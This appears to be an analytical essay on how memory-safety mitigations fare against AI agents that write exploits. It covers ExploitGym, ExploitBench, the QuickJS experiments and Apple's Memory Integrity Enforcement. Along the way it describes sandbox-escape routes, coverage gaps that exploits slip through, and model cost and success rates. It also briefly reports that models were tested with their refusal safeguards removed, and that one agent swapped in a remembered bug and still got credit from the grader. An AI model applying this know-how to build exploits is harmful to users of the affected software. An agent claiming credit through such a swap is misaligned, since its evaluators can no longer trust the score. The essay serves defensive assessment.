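The gap between 29% and 18% comes mostly from V8, where Mythos Preview kept 45% of its exploits and GPT-5.5 kept 11%. Outside V8, they kept 24% and 19%, which are too close to rank the two models with confidence.

Wang and colleagues deliberately included some bugs in V8's heap sandbox alongside bugs elsewhere in V8. Turning on the sandbox is unlikely to do much against an attacker who already has a bug in it. The published counts don't separate the two kinds of bug, so some of the 17 surviving V8 exploits may have relied on those sandbox bugs rather than on the agent finding its own way out of a sound sandbox.

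In the kernel, GPT-5.5 did better than Mythos Preview both with and without the defenses, but the numbers are small. Keeping 3 of 12 exploits is compatible with a true rate of about 9% to 53%. No other model solved more than one kernel task, even without defenses. Wang and colleagues say the kernel is hard to attack even without the defenses because all running programs share its heap, which makes memory layout difficult to predict; many of its bugs depend on timing that the attacker does not fully control; and a crash gives little information about what went wrong.

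The surviving exploits worked in ways that fit the theory of random secrets and leaks. According to Wang and colleagues, agents sometimes got past ASLR because they needed to guess only a few of the random bits. Some got past KASLR using a leak, and some escaped the V8 sandbox using publicly known methods.

Guessing was also easier than it would be against a real target, because an agent could request a clean copy of the target at any time and no one was watching for crashes. The experiment therefore tested ASLR under the conditions in which a short secret protects least.

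The value of a 71% drop depends on how many bugs the attacker has. Suppose each exploit for a program has a 29% chance of surviving the defenses, independently of the others. An attacker with five exploits then gets through 82% of the time, and one with ten gets through 97% of the time. Real exploits are not independent, because one good leak can get many of them past the defenses and one good defense can stop many. Still, the same defenses protect a program with few remaining bugs much better than one with many.

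### Six hours instead of two

A two-hour limit is arbitrary if attackers can easily run models for longer, so Wang and colleagues also gave two models six hours per task, apparently with the defenses off again. Claude Opus 4.6 made nearly all of its progress in the first 30 minutes, with 15 exploits after two hours and 16 after six. Mythos Preview rose from 127 exploits after two hours to 204 after six and was still gaining when time ran out.

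Cheap labor does not remove every limit on an attacker, as the result for Opus 4.6 shows. Four more hours on each of 898 tasks produced only one more exploit. The model was limited by skill, so an attacker with a large budget would have done better to switch models than to pay for more time. Mythos Preview was still limited by time. It produced 127 exploits in the first two hours and 77 more in the last four, a slower rate but with no sign of levelling off.

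An attacker can also combine models. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 solved 91 of the same tasks in the main run, but Mythos Preview also solved 66 that GPT-5.5 did not, and GPT-5.5 solved 29 that Mythos Preview did not. Across all models, including the longer runs, agents solved 239 tasks.

The published results don't include a six-hour run with the defenses on, which would be the best available test of whether these defenses are friction or hard barriers. If they are friction, an agent with more hours should gradually recover the exploits it lost, and the gap between the curves with defenses on and off should narrow, whereas a hard barrier should make the curve with defenses on level off well below the other. The results contain only one measurement with defenses on for each model, which is compatible with either outcome.

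### What the design leaves open

Wang and colleagues switched on the defenses in each group together, so the counts can't be used to tell which defense stopped which exploit. The paired defenses work very differently. In the kernel, for example, an exploit may have failed because KASLR hid an address or because the agent could no longer reach the buggy code. The software allows each defense to be switched on separately. GPT-5.5 cost about $35 per task on average, so rerunning its 120 solved tasks with each defense on by itself would cost roughly $8,000.

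The reruns also lack a control group. An agent that solves a task once may fail the next time through bad luck, and the comparison counts every such failure as a success for the defenses. In a six-hour run without added defenses, Mythos Preview had solved 127 tasks after two hours, compared with 157 in the main run. At least 30 of the original 157 were therefore not solved again in that time, though the agent may also have paced itself differently because it had longer to work. The 45 exploits that survived the defenses are 29% of 157 but 35% of 127. The defenses still stopped most of the exploits, but some of the failures attributed to them would probably have happened anyway.

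Two other choices make the agents look weaker against defenses than they may be. Tasks that a model failed with the defenses off were never tried with them on, although a second attempt might have solved a few. The reruns also left out cases where an agent had captured the flag through a bug other than the assigned one, 69 for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5. Usually the agent had noticed a more useful bug close to the assigned one. Less often, it had decided that the assigned bug was not exploitable and searched elsewhere in the program. Excluding these captures is reasonable when measuring how dangerous a particular bug is, but a real attacker can use any bug that works, and switching to a better one is an obvious response when a defense blocks the first.

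Each task also got only one attempt, while an attacker can try as often as the budget allows. At GPT-5.5's average cost, $1,000 buys about 29 attempts. Nobody has published how much repeated attempts would raise the counts with defenses on.

Agents may also do worse in the real world than in these tests. They were given a known bug and an input that triggers it, so they did not have to search for one. The V8 tasks used the engine without the rest of the browser, so even a successful exploit would not have taken over a user's computer. The benchmark does not cover Windows, iOS or Android, and it has no switches for control-flow integrity, shadow stacks or memory tagging. Many of the 898 bugs may not be exploitable by anyone, so the share of tasks solved is a poor estimate of how many dangerous bugs an agent can exploit.

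The comparison between companies is also slightly uneven. Cheng and colleagues write that all models had identical prompts, but Wang and colleagues report that Mythos Preview had an extra instruction file. This has little effect on comparisons of the same model with and without defenses, but it makes small differences between models less reliable.

### Models released since May

Newer models score higher on ExploitGym, but the published scores provide little evidence about mitigations. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5 (a report on the model's tests and risks) gives results for two and six hours, with the defenses off. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, reports an improvement over Mythos 5 on a slightly smaller set of 869 tasks. It mentions that the defenses can be on or off but does not compare the two settings. In both cases, the tested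 model also judged its own exploits.

OpenAI's scores also don't show whether the share of exploits that survive defenses has kept rising. OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports that a specialized model, GPT-5.6-Cyber, did better on ExploitGym than the general model it is based on. OpenAI adds that another benchmark, ExploitBench, is harder partly because more protections stay on, which implies that at least some were off in its ExploitGym runs. The news site Forkast reports a score of 33.7% for GPT-5.6 with six hours per task, up from 15.1% for GPT-5.5. CyberMaterial, another news site, reports 39.5% for a specialized version of GPT-5.5, up from 25.95% for an earlier preview. The large differences between versions of GPT-5.5 are a reason not to compare scores from different setups directly.

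The closest thing to an on/off comparison for a newer model involves network attacks rather than memory corruption. The UK's AI Security Institute tested Claude Opus 5 on simulated company networks, in findings reprinted by Anthropic. On a network called "The Last Ones", the model completed the whole attack in 8 of 10 attempts. A similar network called "Doing Life" adds basic protections: anti-virus software on every machine, no outdated protocols, and signed traffic that an intruder cannot alter in transit. No model the institute has tested has completed the attack on "Doing Life", but Opus 5 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than any earlier model. The networks also differ in other ways, so the protections may not explain all of the difference in results. Nobody was defending either network or responding to the alarms that went off.

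The available evidence on the strongest recent models comes from tests that did not include runs with the defenses switched off. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) states that the model, given the right tools and access, can find unknown flaws and develop new ways to exploit them "across many well-protected systems" without step-by-step human guidance. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, describes trials on real software and hardware with no planted bugs. GPT-6 Astra beat GPT-5.6 Sol on the easy, medium and hard challenges, but most of the medium and hard ones remained unsolved, and neither model solved any in the most difficult group.

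## Experiments with every defense left on

ExploitGym's main run had the defenses off, and its reruns with them on covered only bugs that an agent had already exploited. Two other experiments had the defenses on from the start. In one, agents attacked V8 in the configuration that Chrome's users have. In the other, they attacked a much smaller JavaScript engine with more defenses than most programs have. The results seem to conflict. Agents got past every defense in the small engine as long as they had budget left, while several models stopped at one defense in V8 with part of their budget unspent.

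### The V8 heap sandbox

That defense is V8's heap sandbox. JavaScript objects often refer to other data, such as another object or a buffer of bytes. If an object stored the full address of that data, an attacker who could overwrite the object could replace it with any other address, and V8 would then read or write there.

V8's developers therefore keep JavaScript objects in one isolated region of memory. A reference to something inside the region is stored as an offset from the region's start, and the offset has too few bits to reach past the end. For something outside, the object holds only an index into a table of real addresses. The table lies outside the region, where a corrupted object cannot change it. An attacker who overwrites the index can pick a different entry in the table but cannot make up an address.

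The scheme uses no secret, so an attacker has nothing to guess or leak. Its designers assume that the attacker already controls everything inside the region, and they try to keep that control from spreading. To get out, the attacker needs a flaw in the sandbox itself, such as a reference that still holds a raw address, or code outside the region that uses a value from inside without checking it. The sandbox adds to r in the inequality V > w·h + r, by an amount that depends on how many such flaws remain.

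Chrome has another sandbox around the whole process that displays a page. An attacker who escapes the heap sandbox and runs code controls something like one browser tab, as Cheng and colleagues describe it, but not yet the computer.

### How far nine models got in V8

*ExploitBench* (Lee and Brumley, 2026) tested nine models on 41 V8 bugs that developers had already fixed. The heap sandbox, ASLR and stack canaries were on in every run. The agent got the source code, a short description of the bug, and the fix, which points to the faulty lines. It did not get an input that triggers the bug, although some fixes include a test that partly serves as one. The agent's position resembles that of an attacker who studies a published fix to attack people who have not installed it.

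Each run could last up to 300 turns, where a turn is one round of thinking plus one use of a tool. Lee and Brumley limited turns rather than time because some models in ExploitGym got about eight times as many turns as others in the same two hours. Each model had three runs per bug, and the report counts the best result of the three.

ExploitBench has 16 separate checks, grouped into five tiers:

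- reaching the faulty code
- triggering the bug, so that the vulnerable version behaves differently from the fixed one
- gaining control inside the sandbox, such as reading or writing chosen memory there
- gaining access outside the sandbox, by learning addresses there or by reading or writing memory
- taking over what the program does next and running code of the attacker's choice

A program, rather than an AI judge, grades the submissions. It runs each one three times, each time with a different memory layout, and gives credit only if all three runs succeed. In the experiment's main arm, agents submitted 429 attempts that contained a fixed address, and all of them failed. Random placement still defeats an exploit that relies on an address from an earlier run.

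The table gives the number of bugs, out of 41, on which each model reached each tier in the main arm. The last column is the average cost per run, including failed runs.

| Model | Reached the bug | Triggered it | Control inside the sandbox | Access outside it | Ran code | Cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | 41 | 37 | 35 | 21 | 18 | $203.93 |
| GPT-5.5 | 41 | 27 | 13 | 2 | 0 | $51.40 |
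| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 23 | 16 | 0 | 0 | $28.04 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 41 | 24 | 12 | 0 | 0 | $29.56 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 41 | 21 | 10 | 0 | 0 | $35.45 |
| GLM-5.1 | 38 | 13 | 3 | 0 | 0 | $6.49 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 41 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $5.41 |
| MiniMax M2.7 | 40 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.77 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 40 | 5 | 0 | 0 | 0 | $0.81 |

Of the nine models, only Mythos Preview was not publicly available at the time. Together, the eight public models gained control inside the sandbox 54 times and escaped it twice. The three weakest never got far enough to test the sandbox.

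The sandbox stopped Mythos Preview from getting out on 14 (40%) of the 35 bugs that gave it control inside. It stopped the public models 96% of the time. Lee and Brumley write that Mythos Preview met no boundary anywhere on the ladder, but they base this on the other 21 bugs, where it had already got out.

The defenses behind the sandbox stopped much less than the sandbox did. Once Mythos Preview had any access outside it, the model went on to run code using 18 of 21 bugs. ASLR, for example, does little to stop an attacker who can read memory across the whole process.

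The weaker models got furthest with bugs in how V8 handles WebAssembly, a compact format for running compiled programs in a browser, because the relevant code is fairly small and self-contained. They rarely got even a crash from bugs in V8's optimizing compilers. Mythos Preview succeeded with both kinds, so a defender who ranks bugs by how hard they look to exploit may be planning for a weaker attacker than the one they face.

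Human experts can misjudge this too. Lee and the person who wrote an earlier exploit for one of the 41 bugs had discussed a plan for exploiting it and dismissed the plan as too complex. Mythos Preview carried it out, so the complexity that deterred the two specialists was only friction. According to Cheng and colleagues, the publicly known exploits for this bug depended partly on luck, whereas the model's version worked nearly every time. The added reliability also matters for online attempts.

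### Skill or persistence

Lee and Brumley conclude that most of the models lacked skill rather than turns. Failed runs stalled with widely varying numbers of turns left, whereas they should have clustered at turn 300 if the turn limit had been the problem.

A run might also end early because the model gave up too soon. In a second arm, Lee and Brumley therefore added prompts that told a model to continue if it stopped, or to test its work if it had not done so for a while. With these prompts, GPT-5.5 gained control inside the sandbox on 22 bugs instead of 13, but it escaped the sandbox on only one, down from two.

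Additional runs did not help Mythos Preview much either. The second arm gave it three more runs per bug, and it ran code on 16 bugs, most of which it had already exploited in the main arm. Cheng and colleagues count 21 bugs across both arms, up from 18 in the main arm alone. If each of the 23 bugs left after the main arm had a 30% chance of being exploited in any one run, three more runs should have added about 15. The model probably could not exploit most of them, at least within 300 turns.

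The turn limit may have mattered more for Mythos Preview than for the others. The 41 runs in which it got outside the sandbox took 206 turns on average, so the limit probably cut off some runs that would have succeeded. Lee and Brumley's averages for Mythos Preview rise from 63 turns to reach the bug to 139 to gain control inside the sandbox and 206 to get outside it. That rise is less steep than the roughly tenfold increase per step that they cite when arguing against a larger budget.

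### The price of a V8 exploit

One run of Mythos Preview cost $204 on average. Three runs on each of 41 bugs, 123 in all, cost about $25,000. The model exploited 18 of the bugs, so the cost per exploited bug was about $1,400, including failed runs.

For comparison with the human market, Google's v8CTF program pays $10,000 for the first working exploit of each of these bugs, even though the fix is already public. RAND's estimate of $52,500 per exploit is harder to compare because it also covers finding the bug.

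An attacker who picks the right bug pays far less than $1,400. On one WebAssembly bug, all three of Mythos Preview's runs succeeded, at a median cost of $43. The software around the model also affects the cost. GPT-5.5 cost about $51 per run in Lee and Brumley's standard setup but about $10 in Codex, OpenAI's coding tool. The 123 Codex runs cost about $1,200 in total and exploited one bug, the same WebAssembly bug, to run code.

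The two models cost similar amounts per exploited bug, about $1,200 and $1,400, but one exploited 18 bugs and the other only one. In the standard setup, GPT-5.5's runs cost about $6,300 and produced no working exploit. Lowering a model's price does not help an attacker if the model cannot find a way out of the sandbox.

A $1,400 exploit costs very little per victim if the attacker has many targets, because it can work against everyone who runs the same unpatched version. To take over the computer rather than just a tab, the attacker would still have to get past Chrome's outer sandbox, and ExploitBench does not include that cost.

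### A small engine with more defenses

In January 2026, four months before ExploitBench, Heelan found a case where persistence did seem to be what mattered. An agent based on Claude Opus 4.5 had found a previously unknown bug in QuickJS, a small JavaScript interpreter, so no public exploit existed for other agents to copy. Heelan had agents based on Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2 write exploits for the bug in six scenarios with different defenses, restrictions and goals. Some scenarios did not let exploits rely on fixed addresses or on knowing the initial state of memory.

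The agents built more than 40 distinct exploits. GPT-5.2 succeeded in all six scenarios and Opus 4.5 in four. Most solutions took less than an hour. Each agent had ten runs of up to 30 million tokens, the small pieces of text that AI companies charge for. A full run of Opus 4.5 cost about $30.

In the hardest scenario, GPT-5.2 had to write a given text to a given file. Heelan had removed every function QuickJS normally uses to access files or the operating system. The program ran with ASLR, W^X, a read-only table of external functions, control-flow integrity, a shadow stack and a system-call filter. The agent found a solution after a little more than three hours and 50 million tokens, for about $50. Heelan was running four agents in parallel, so the total cost was closer to $150.

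On the harder challenges, spending more kept producing solutions until Heelan's budget ran out. *AI and Security*, a report on the experiment by the German technology news site heise online, points out that a medium-sized criminal group could afford even a thousand times $50.

### What the last three defenses check

Control-flow integrity restricts each jump to a list of permitted destinations, which is long in coarse versions and short in the fine-grained version Heelan used. A permitted destination may still be the wrong one at that moment, and the check does not cover the ordinary data a program uses to make decisions. It also protects only code compiled with it. Heelan had compiled QuickJS itself that way, but a program also runs code from shared libraries, which have to be compiled that way separately.

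A shadow stack catches forged return addresses, which attackers commonly use to get around W^X by chaining pieces of the program's own code. It does not stop attacks that use other jumps or corrupted data.

A system-call filter limits what an attacker can do after taking control of a program. To open a file or start another program, a program has to send the kernel a request, called a system call. The filter sets which of these requests the kernel refuses. Heelan's filter prevented the program from starting a shell, which runs typed commands and is a common goal of exploits. But it still allowed the program to write a file, which was the goal of this exploit. A filter has to allow whatever the program needs for its normal work, and the kernel treats an allowed request the same way whether it comes from the program's own logic or from an attacker.

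All three defenses worked as intended, but GPT-5.2's exploit took a route that none of them covered. It got existing library code to make the calls it needed, without relying on forged return addresses or starting a shell.

### Sound checks and incomplete coverage

Heelan stresses that none of the exploits broke a protection in a new, general way. The agents used known flaws and gaps in how people deploy these defenses, as human exploit writers usually do. The combinations were new, and Heelan found no description anywhere of the solution to the hardest scenario, though professionals may well know it.

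A check is sound if it catches every violation of the rule it enforces, and its coverage is the share of an attacker's possible routes to which that rule applies. A hardware shadow stack is nearly sound, but it covers only returns. Extra effort does not help an attacker get a forged return address past the shadow stack, but it can help them find a route that has no check. An agent can do that search offline on its own copy of the program.

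The same mitigation can therefore block one route completely but only slow the attack as a whole. Adding another check, even a sound one, does not help if it has the same gap as the existing ones. In the hardest scenario, QuickJS had at least six defenses, and the attack succeeded through one route that none of them covered.

Knowledge of such gaps used to be part of an exploit writer's expertise, but models now acquire much of it in training. Many exploits can use the same gap, just as they can use the same leak, so closing it can break them all. A vendor might close a gap by compiling the shared libraries with control-flow integrity or by limiting which files a program may write.

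heise online maintains that established security methods also work against AI-assisted attacks and that the challenge is to get everyone to use them. That is plausible for methods that prevent bugs or remove them. Heelan's hardest scenario is a counterexample for mitigations, since the program had most of the familiar ones and the agent still reached its goal.

The V8 heap sandbox also depends on coverage. Its rule is sound for every reference that goes through the table, but V8 has millions of lines of code, and one forgotten raw address can be enough to defeat it. Such a flaw is much harder to find than a gap around QuickJS. Heelan had warned that QuickJS has about a tenth of the code of the engines in Chrome and Firefox and is at least ten times less complex, so success there did not prove that the same models could attack a browser. The warning was justified, since GPT-5.2 solved every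 QuickJS scenario but the newer GPT-5.5 did not run code on a single V8 bug in the main arm of ExploitBench. Size may not be the only reason for the difference, because QuickJS has nothing like the heap sandbox.

The two experiments are therefore consistent. Spending more tokens produces more exploits when the model can find the gaps, but otherwise makes little difference until someone releases a better model.

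### Better models and newer bugs

Better models came within months. *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's announcement of the model it released in September 2026, lists ExploitBench scores of 100% for Astra, 78.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol and 70% for Claude Opus 5. OpenAI tested its models without the safeguards that make the public version of Astra refuse to write exploits. In OpenAI's scoring, a bug earns full credit if any of five attempts runs code, and partial credit otherwise. Astra therefore ran code on all 41 bugs, and did so even at the lowest reasoning effort tested.

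Anthropic did not train Opus 5 specifically for cybersecurity and attributes its skill in that field to general improvement. A company may therefore make its model better at getting past mitigations without intending to.

The perfect score overstates what Astra can do against current software, because the model may have read about these bugs during training. OpenAI describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned bug, then recalled a different V8 bug that became public later and exploited that one instead. This also shows a weakness in ExploitBench, whose grader gave credit for the exploit even though Lee and Brumley consider their checks aligned with the intended bug by design. Each of the 41 targets is an old version of V8 that still has the other holes developers have since closed, and some of those holes may be in the sandbox.

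OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious V8 bugs disclosed between June and August 2026, after Astra's training data ended. The agents had to run code in V8 and in official Chrome releases for Linux. OpenAI reports a success rate of 39.0% for Astra and 5.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol. With fewer limits on the length of a run, Sol reached 11.5%. This increase qualifies Lee and Brumley's conclusion about persistence, since the limit on turns had held back at least one strong model.

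The drop from 100% to 39.0% has several possible causes. Astra could no longer rely on remembered bugs, and the newer versions of V8 had fewer known gaps. Some of the 20 bugs may also be impossible to exploit under the test's conditions, and the two percentages may not measure exactly the same thing. For a defender with up-to-date software, 39.0% is the more relevant number, though it comes from only 20 bugs in a company's own test.

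Anthropic reports that Claude Mythos 5.1 ran code in 222 of 410 ExploitBench runs, or 54%. Without extra prompts, it passed an average of 11.80 of the 16 checks. The Decoder's *New benchmark shows Claude Mythos and GPT-5.5 can develop real browser exploits* gives Mythos Preview's average as 9.55. Mythos 5.1 also produced working exploits in 245 of 250 trials, or 98%, on a test that used Firefox's JavaScript engine without the browser's process sandbox and other defenses. The engines and tasks differ, so the gap between the two rates doesn't measure any one defense, but the lower rate on ExploitBench is what one would expect if V8's defenses still stop a good share of attempts.

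Neither company seems to have published ExploitBench scores for the models it released in November. The original 41 bugs could not measure much further progress, because one model already has a perfect score.

Astra can also find additional bugs when an exploit needs them. During the test on recent bugs, it discovered two unknown vulnerabilities on its own and used them in an exploit chain. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes separate tests, led by experts, in which the model built an exploit chain against a hardened browser. When the browser opened a file, the chain escaped the sandbox and ran commands on the computer. Astra also combined several vulnerabilities in a hardened operating system to raise an ordinary user's rights to full control. OpenAI doesn't name either product or report costs or the number of failed attempts, so the cost per exploit can't be calculated from these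 results.

Such results are still far from routine. In Irregular's tests on real systems, Astra solved 39% of the hard challenges, up from 17% for GPT-5.6 Sol.

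## Vendor tests and outside attacks: Apple's memory tagging

None of these experiments included memory tagging. Apple's in-house attackers and outsiders have since tested the company's version, called Memory Integrity Enforcement (MIE). Apple introduced it in September 2025 on all iPhone 17 models and the iPhone Air, and Macs with the M5 chip also have it. Apple worked on it for about five years, mainly to stop mercenary spyware. These commercial attack tools, usually linked to states, target a few people with exploit chains that cost millions of dollars.

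### How Memory Integrity Enforcement works

MIE starts with the allocator, the part of the system that gives programs blocks of memory and takes them back. An attacker with a memory-corruption bug usually wants the program to interpret the same memory in two ways. For example, a program might give back a block that held a pointer, then use it again by mistake. If the block now holds text from the attacker, the program treats that text as a pointer.

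Apple's allocators make this harder by placing blocks on different pages of memory according to their type, meaning what the program uses them for. The attacker's text then can't easily end up where the pointer was. This separation needs no tags, and iPhones had it in the kernel years before MIE. But a page on iOS is 16 kilobytes, according to Apple's *Memory Integrity Enforcement*, and many small blocks of the same type share one. The allocators cannot protect these blocks from each other, so Apple uses tags there. Checking tags slows software down, so Apple leaves the larger blocks to the allocators.

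The allocator gives neighboring blocks different tags, so the hardware catches an overflow into the next block every time. When the allocator reuses a block, it changes the tag, so an old pointer to the block no longer matches. Detection depends on chance only when an attacker tries to guess a tag. If the tags don't match, the processor stops the access, and the operating system can end the program.

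The chip designer Arm published the underlying technology, the Memory Tagging Extension, in 2019 as a tool for finding bugs. Apple judged it too weak as a defense and worked with Arm on an enhanced version, published in 2022. One weakness was that the original hardware did not check access to untagged memory, such as a program's global variables, so an attacker could still use a bug in tagged memory to change untagged data nearby. In the enhanced version, an attacker must know a tagged region's tag to reach untagged memory from it.

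Apple also rejected a faster mode of the original design, in which the processor lets a bad access go through and reports it slightly later. The delay gives an attacker time to act before the system ends the program. Nearly free attacker effort would make this weakness worse, because an attacker can practice offline until the exploit usually finishes in time. Immediate checking removes the delay. According to the *Operating system integrity* page of Apple's security guide, the enhanced version supports only immediate checking.

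The remaining measures keep the tags secret. The hardest leaks to prevent come from speculative execution, in which a processor predicts what it will have to do next and starts early. It discards the work if the prediction was wrong, but small differences in timing can still reveal a secret. An attacker can use this to test guesses at a tag without causing the crashes that normally limit guessing. Apple designed its processors so that tag values cannot influence this early work. It cites StickyTags and TikTag, published research that used speculative execution to bypass memory tagging on Google's Pixel phones.

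Apple also frequently reseeds the random-number generator that picks the tags, which makes them harder to predict. The protection against Spectre variant 1, another kind of speculative leak, is only partial. Apple estimates that an attacker would typically need 25 or more suitable pieces of code to succeed more than 95% of the time, or fewer if one of them is related to the bug being exploited.

MIE protects the kernel and more than 70 other processes, but outside developers have to turn it on for their own apps. Tagging needs an A19 or M5 chip or later, so older devices benefit only from the allocators.

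### Apple's own attackers

Apple's offensive research team attacked the design from 2020 to 2025, first on paper, then in simulations and finally on prototype hardware. The team took exploit chains that attackers had used against Apple's systems and tried to make them work again under MIE. Those chains were written before MIE existed, and Apple acknowledges that attackers will adapt. The team therefore also picked recent vulnerabilities that seemed most likely to remain exploitable and listed every way of exploiting each one.

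Apple published the results for six of the real exploit chains, and its team could not rebuild any of them, even by replacing the blocked bugs with new ones. That is a stronger result than blocking six old attacks, because attackers can usually swap one memory-corruption bug for another. Apple adds that MIE interferes early, when an attacker can still do very little, and that breaking one step often makes most of the rest of the chain useless.

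Some bugs survived memory tagging. Apple's example is an overflow within a single block of memory. A block can hold several pieces of data, such as a name followed by a number, but it has only one tag. If the name is too long and overwrites the number, the tag still matches. Apple says such bugs are extremely rare, that even fewer would support a complete attack, and that the surviving effects are unreliable.

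A vendor has advantages in testing its own product. Apple's internal attack team knew the design in detail, had years to work on it and could test hardware that outsiders couldn't buy. A failed attack by such a team is stronger evidence that the design is secure than a brief failed attempt by outsiders. When the team succeeded, Apple could change the design before release, and Apple says these changes eliminated whole attack strategies.

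The team that looked for weaknesses also guided the design, so the weaknesses that remained were the ones it had not thought of or had judged too unlikely to matter. Apple doesn't say how many recent vulnerabilities the team tried, how long it spent on each or what it would have counted as a success. The survival rate could also be fairly high despite six failures out of six, since even if 39% of such chains could be rebuilt, there would be a 5% chance of six failures in a row. The evaluation mostly predates AI agents that can write exploits, so it measured what skilled people could do with the bugs they had at the time.

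### Six days in spring 2026

The first public counterexample came from Calif, a small security firm, in May 2026. Calif's Bruce Dang found the bugs on April 25. Two colleagues joined him, and by May 1 they had an exploit that gave an ordinary user full control of an M5 Mac running macOS 26.4.1. It used two vulnerabilities and ran on real hardware with MIE active in the kernel. To Calif's knowledge, it was the first public exploit of this kind on a Mac with MIE.

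Six days is well below the median of 22 days in RAND's records, though not unusual there. If three people at Calif worked all seven days, their labor would have cost about $17,000 at RAND's rate, excluding the cost of using the model. Seven days each is an upper estimate, but Calif's experts may well be paid more than RAND assumed. The figure also omits the cost of any failed projects.

Mythos Preview helped find the bugs and assisted throughout. Calif writes that the model found them quickly because they belonged to known classes, but that getting past a new mitigation without help "can be tricky", so human expertise was needed there. This fits the idea that models are strongest where they have many earlier examples to draw on. But this is Calif's own account, and a firm that sells expertise has some interest in showing that experts matter. Calif has not published a run in which the model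 tried the whole task alone, so outsiders cannot tell how far it would have got.

The exploit also falls short of the attack Apple most wanted to prevent, which is spyware sent to a phone. The exploit is local, whereas such spyware first has to break into an app from outside and usually escape a sandbox before it can attack the kernel. MIE can interfere at those stages too. Calif did not demonstrate the attack on an iPhone. iPhones also restrict what an attacker can do after the exploit succeeds, because they run only signed code, while macOS allows any code to run.

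Calif's attack shows that vulnerabilities surviving MIE were less rare, or less unreliable, than Apple had suggested. Apple's team had failed to build a working attack from the vulnerabilities it selected, but Calif, a small firm, built one eight months after launch, using a path it says it found by accident. Apple had not promised that such an attack was impossible, and Calif itself says MIE "was never meant to be hacker-proof".

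### Did the tag check fail?

A reported "bypass" could mean that the hardware accepted a pointer with the wrong tag. That would be a serious flaw in MIE itself and might help an attacker exploit almost any memory bug. It could also mean that the attack did nothing the tags forbid. In that case the check works but doesn't cover every attack, as with the shadow stack in Heelan's experiment.

Calif's July follow-up, *Apple MIE exploitation challenge*, supports the second explanation, at least for the two bugs. It describes both as errors in how macOS handles replies from file servers, so an attack works only if the Mac connects to a server that the attacker controls.

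One is an information leak in the code for WebDAV, a protocol for accessing files over the web. The kernel reserves a large buffer for data from the server. If the server sends nothing, the kernel still returns the whole buffer, including any earlier data left in it. The kernel reads only within the buffer, while it is still in use, so no tag mismatch occurs and the hardware doesn't block the read.

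The other bug is a type confusion in the code for SMB, a common way of sharing files on office networks. The kernel creates an object of one type, and a misleading reply from the server makes the kernel treat it as another. This mistake, too, happens within a valid object. Sorting memory by type does not prevent it either, because the confusion comes from how the kernel reads the reply, not from where the allocator places objects. The bug resembles the overflow within one block, which Apple had already said could survive.

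Calif then combined the bugs to read and write kernel memory, and at some point the exploit had to access memory it had no right to. Neither of Calif's two posts explains how those accesses got past the tags, or whether the leak revealed any tags as well as addresses. Calif calls the exploit "data-only", meaning that it changes data without redirecting which code runs, so defenses that check jumps would not have stopped it. Nothing in the posts suggests that the hardware accepted a wrong tag, but they are not detailed enough to rule it out.

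Apple fixed both bugs on July 27, about eleven weeks after Calif presented the attack at Apple's headquarters. Apple's *About the security content of macOS Tahoe 26.6* (2026) lists them as ordinary bugs, each corrected with "improved memory handling", and mentions no change to MIE. Such notes give only a line or two per bug, so Apple may have changed more than it listed. If Apple left MIE unchanged, another pair of bugs with similar effects might allow a similar attack. Calif considers its pair especially powerful but not unique.

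Macs stayed exposed to this exploit until macOS 26.6. Apple's notes for macOS 26.5, posted in May on the Full Disclosure mailing list, also credit Calif, Claude and Anthropic with finding a kernel bug, but that bug was an integer overflow (a number growing too large for the space reserved for it) and was not part of this attack.

Apple's description also understates how dangerous the type confusion was. In its notes, Apple says only that an app might use the bug to crash the system. An administrator who ranked fixes by these descriptions would have put this one below dozens of others.

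### An open model with the same two bugs

Calif published the bugs in July and invited people and AI systems to build their own exploit before it explained its solution at the Black Hat security conference on August 5. *Calif MIE, Part I* (Suiche, 2026) describes one attempt with Kimi K3, an open model. The agent worked for about 43 hours over five days. It was able to write to kernel memory and read some of it, but it did not gain full control of the system.

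Suiche left the technical choices to the agent and acted more like a reviewer, occasionally telling it that a line of work was a dead end or that it should think harder instead of repeating itself. But the agent started with Calif's detailed description of both bugs, so it did not have to find them, which Mythos Preview had done quickly. The agent wrote the account itself, which is a reason to be cautious about its more flattering judgments of its own work.

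The attempt provides little evidence about memory tagging, because it took place mainly in a virtual machine (a simulated computer) and the account doesn't list tags among the target's defenses. KASLR did more to stop the agent than anything specific to MIE, because the agent could work out the kernel's position only some of the times the machine started. It kept restarting the virtual machine in the hope of getting one of those starts, which would be hard to overlook on somebody else's computer.

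Suiche's agent used an open model, and its progress makes it less safe to assume that only a few companies' models can do serious work on a kernel. In ExploitGym a few months earlier, the open model GLM-5.1 had not exploited any kernel bugs, even with the defenses off. The two results are not directly comparable, because Suiche's agent had a better starting point.

Stronger models may also need less human help than Mythos Preview did in April. GPT-6 Astra's success against a hardened operating system is some evidence of this, but OpenAI did not name the system, and it may not have had MIE.

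### Fewer usable bugs, more bugs found

Apple's evaluation and Calif's exploit are compatible if MIE makes most memory-corruption bugs useless to an attacker but leaves a few exploitable. An attacker's chances of success then depend on how many bugs they can find and what share of them remain exploitable under MIE.

Suppose that one bug in a hundred is usable under MIE, and that whether one bug is usable is independent of the others. An attacker with 10 bugs has a 10% chance of having at least one usable bug. With 100 bugs the chance is 63%, and with 300 it is 95%. A human team that finds a few bugs a year would seldom have a usable one, while a team with agents that find hundreds usually would, even though MIE blocks the same share of bugs in both cases.

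Nobody has published the share of vulnerabilities that survive MIE. Calif reported 38 vulnerabilities to Apple between March and late July, but it does not say how many of them could have survived. The title of its Black Hat talk, to which Suiche links, includes the phrase "building on the ashes of 100 vulnerabilities". If Calif went through about a hundred bugs to find two that worked, MIE filters out most bugs, but the title alone is weak evidence that this is what happened.

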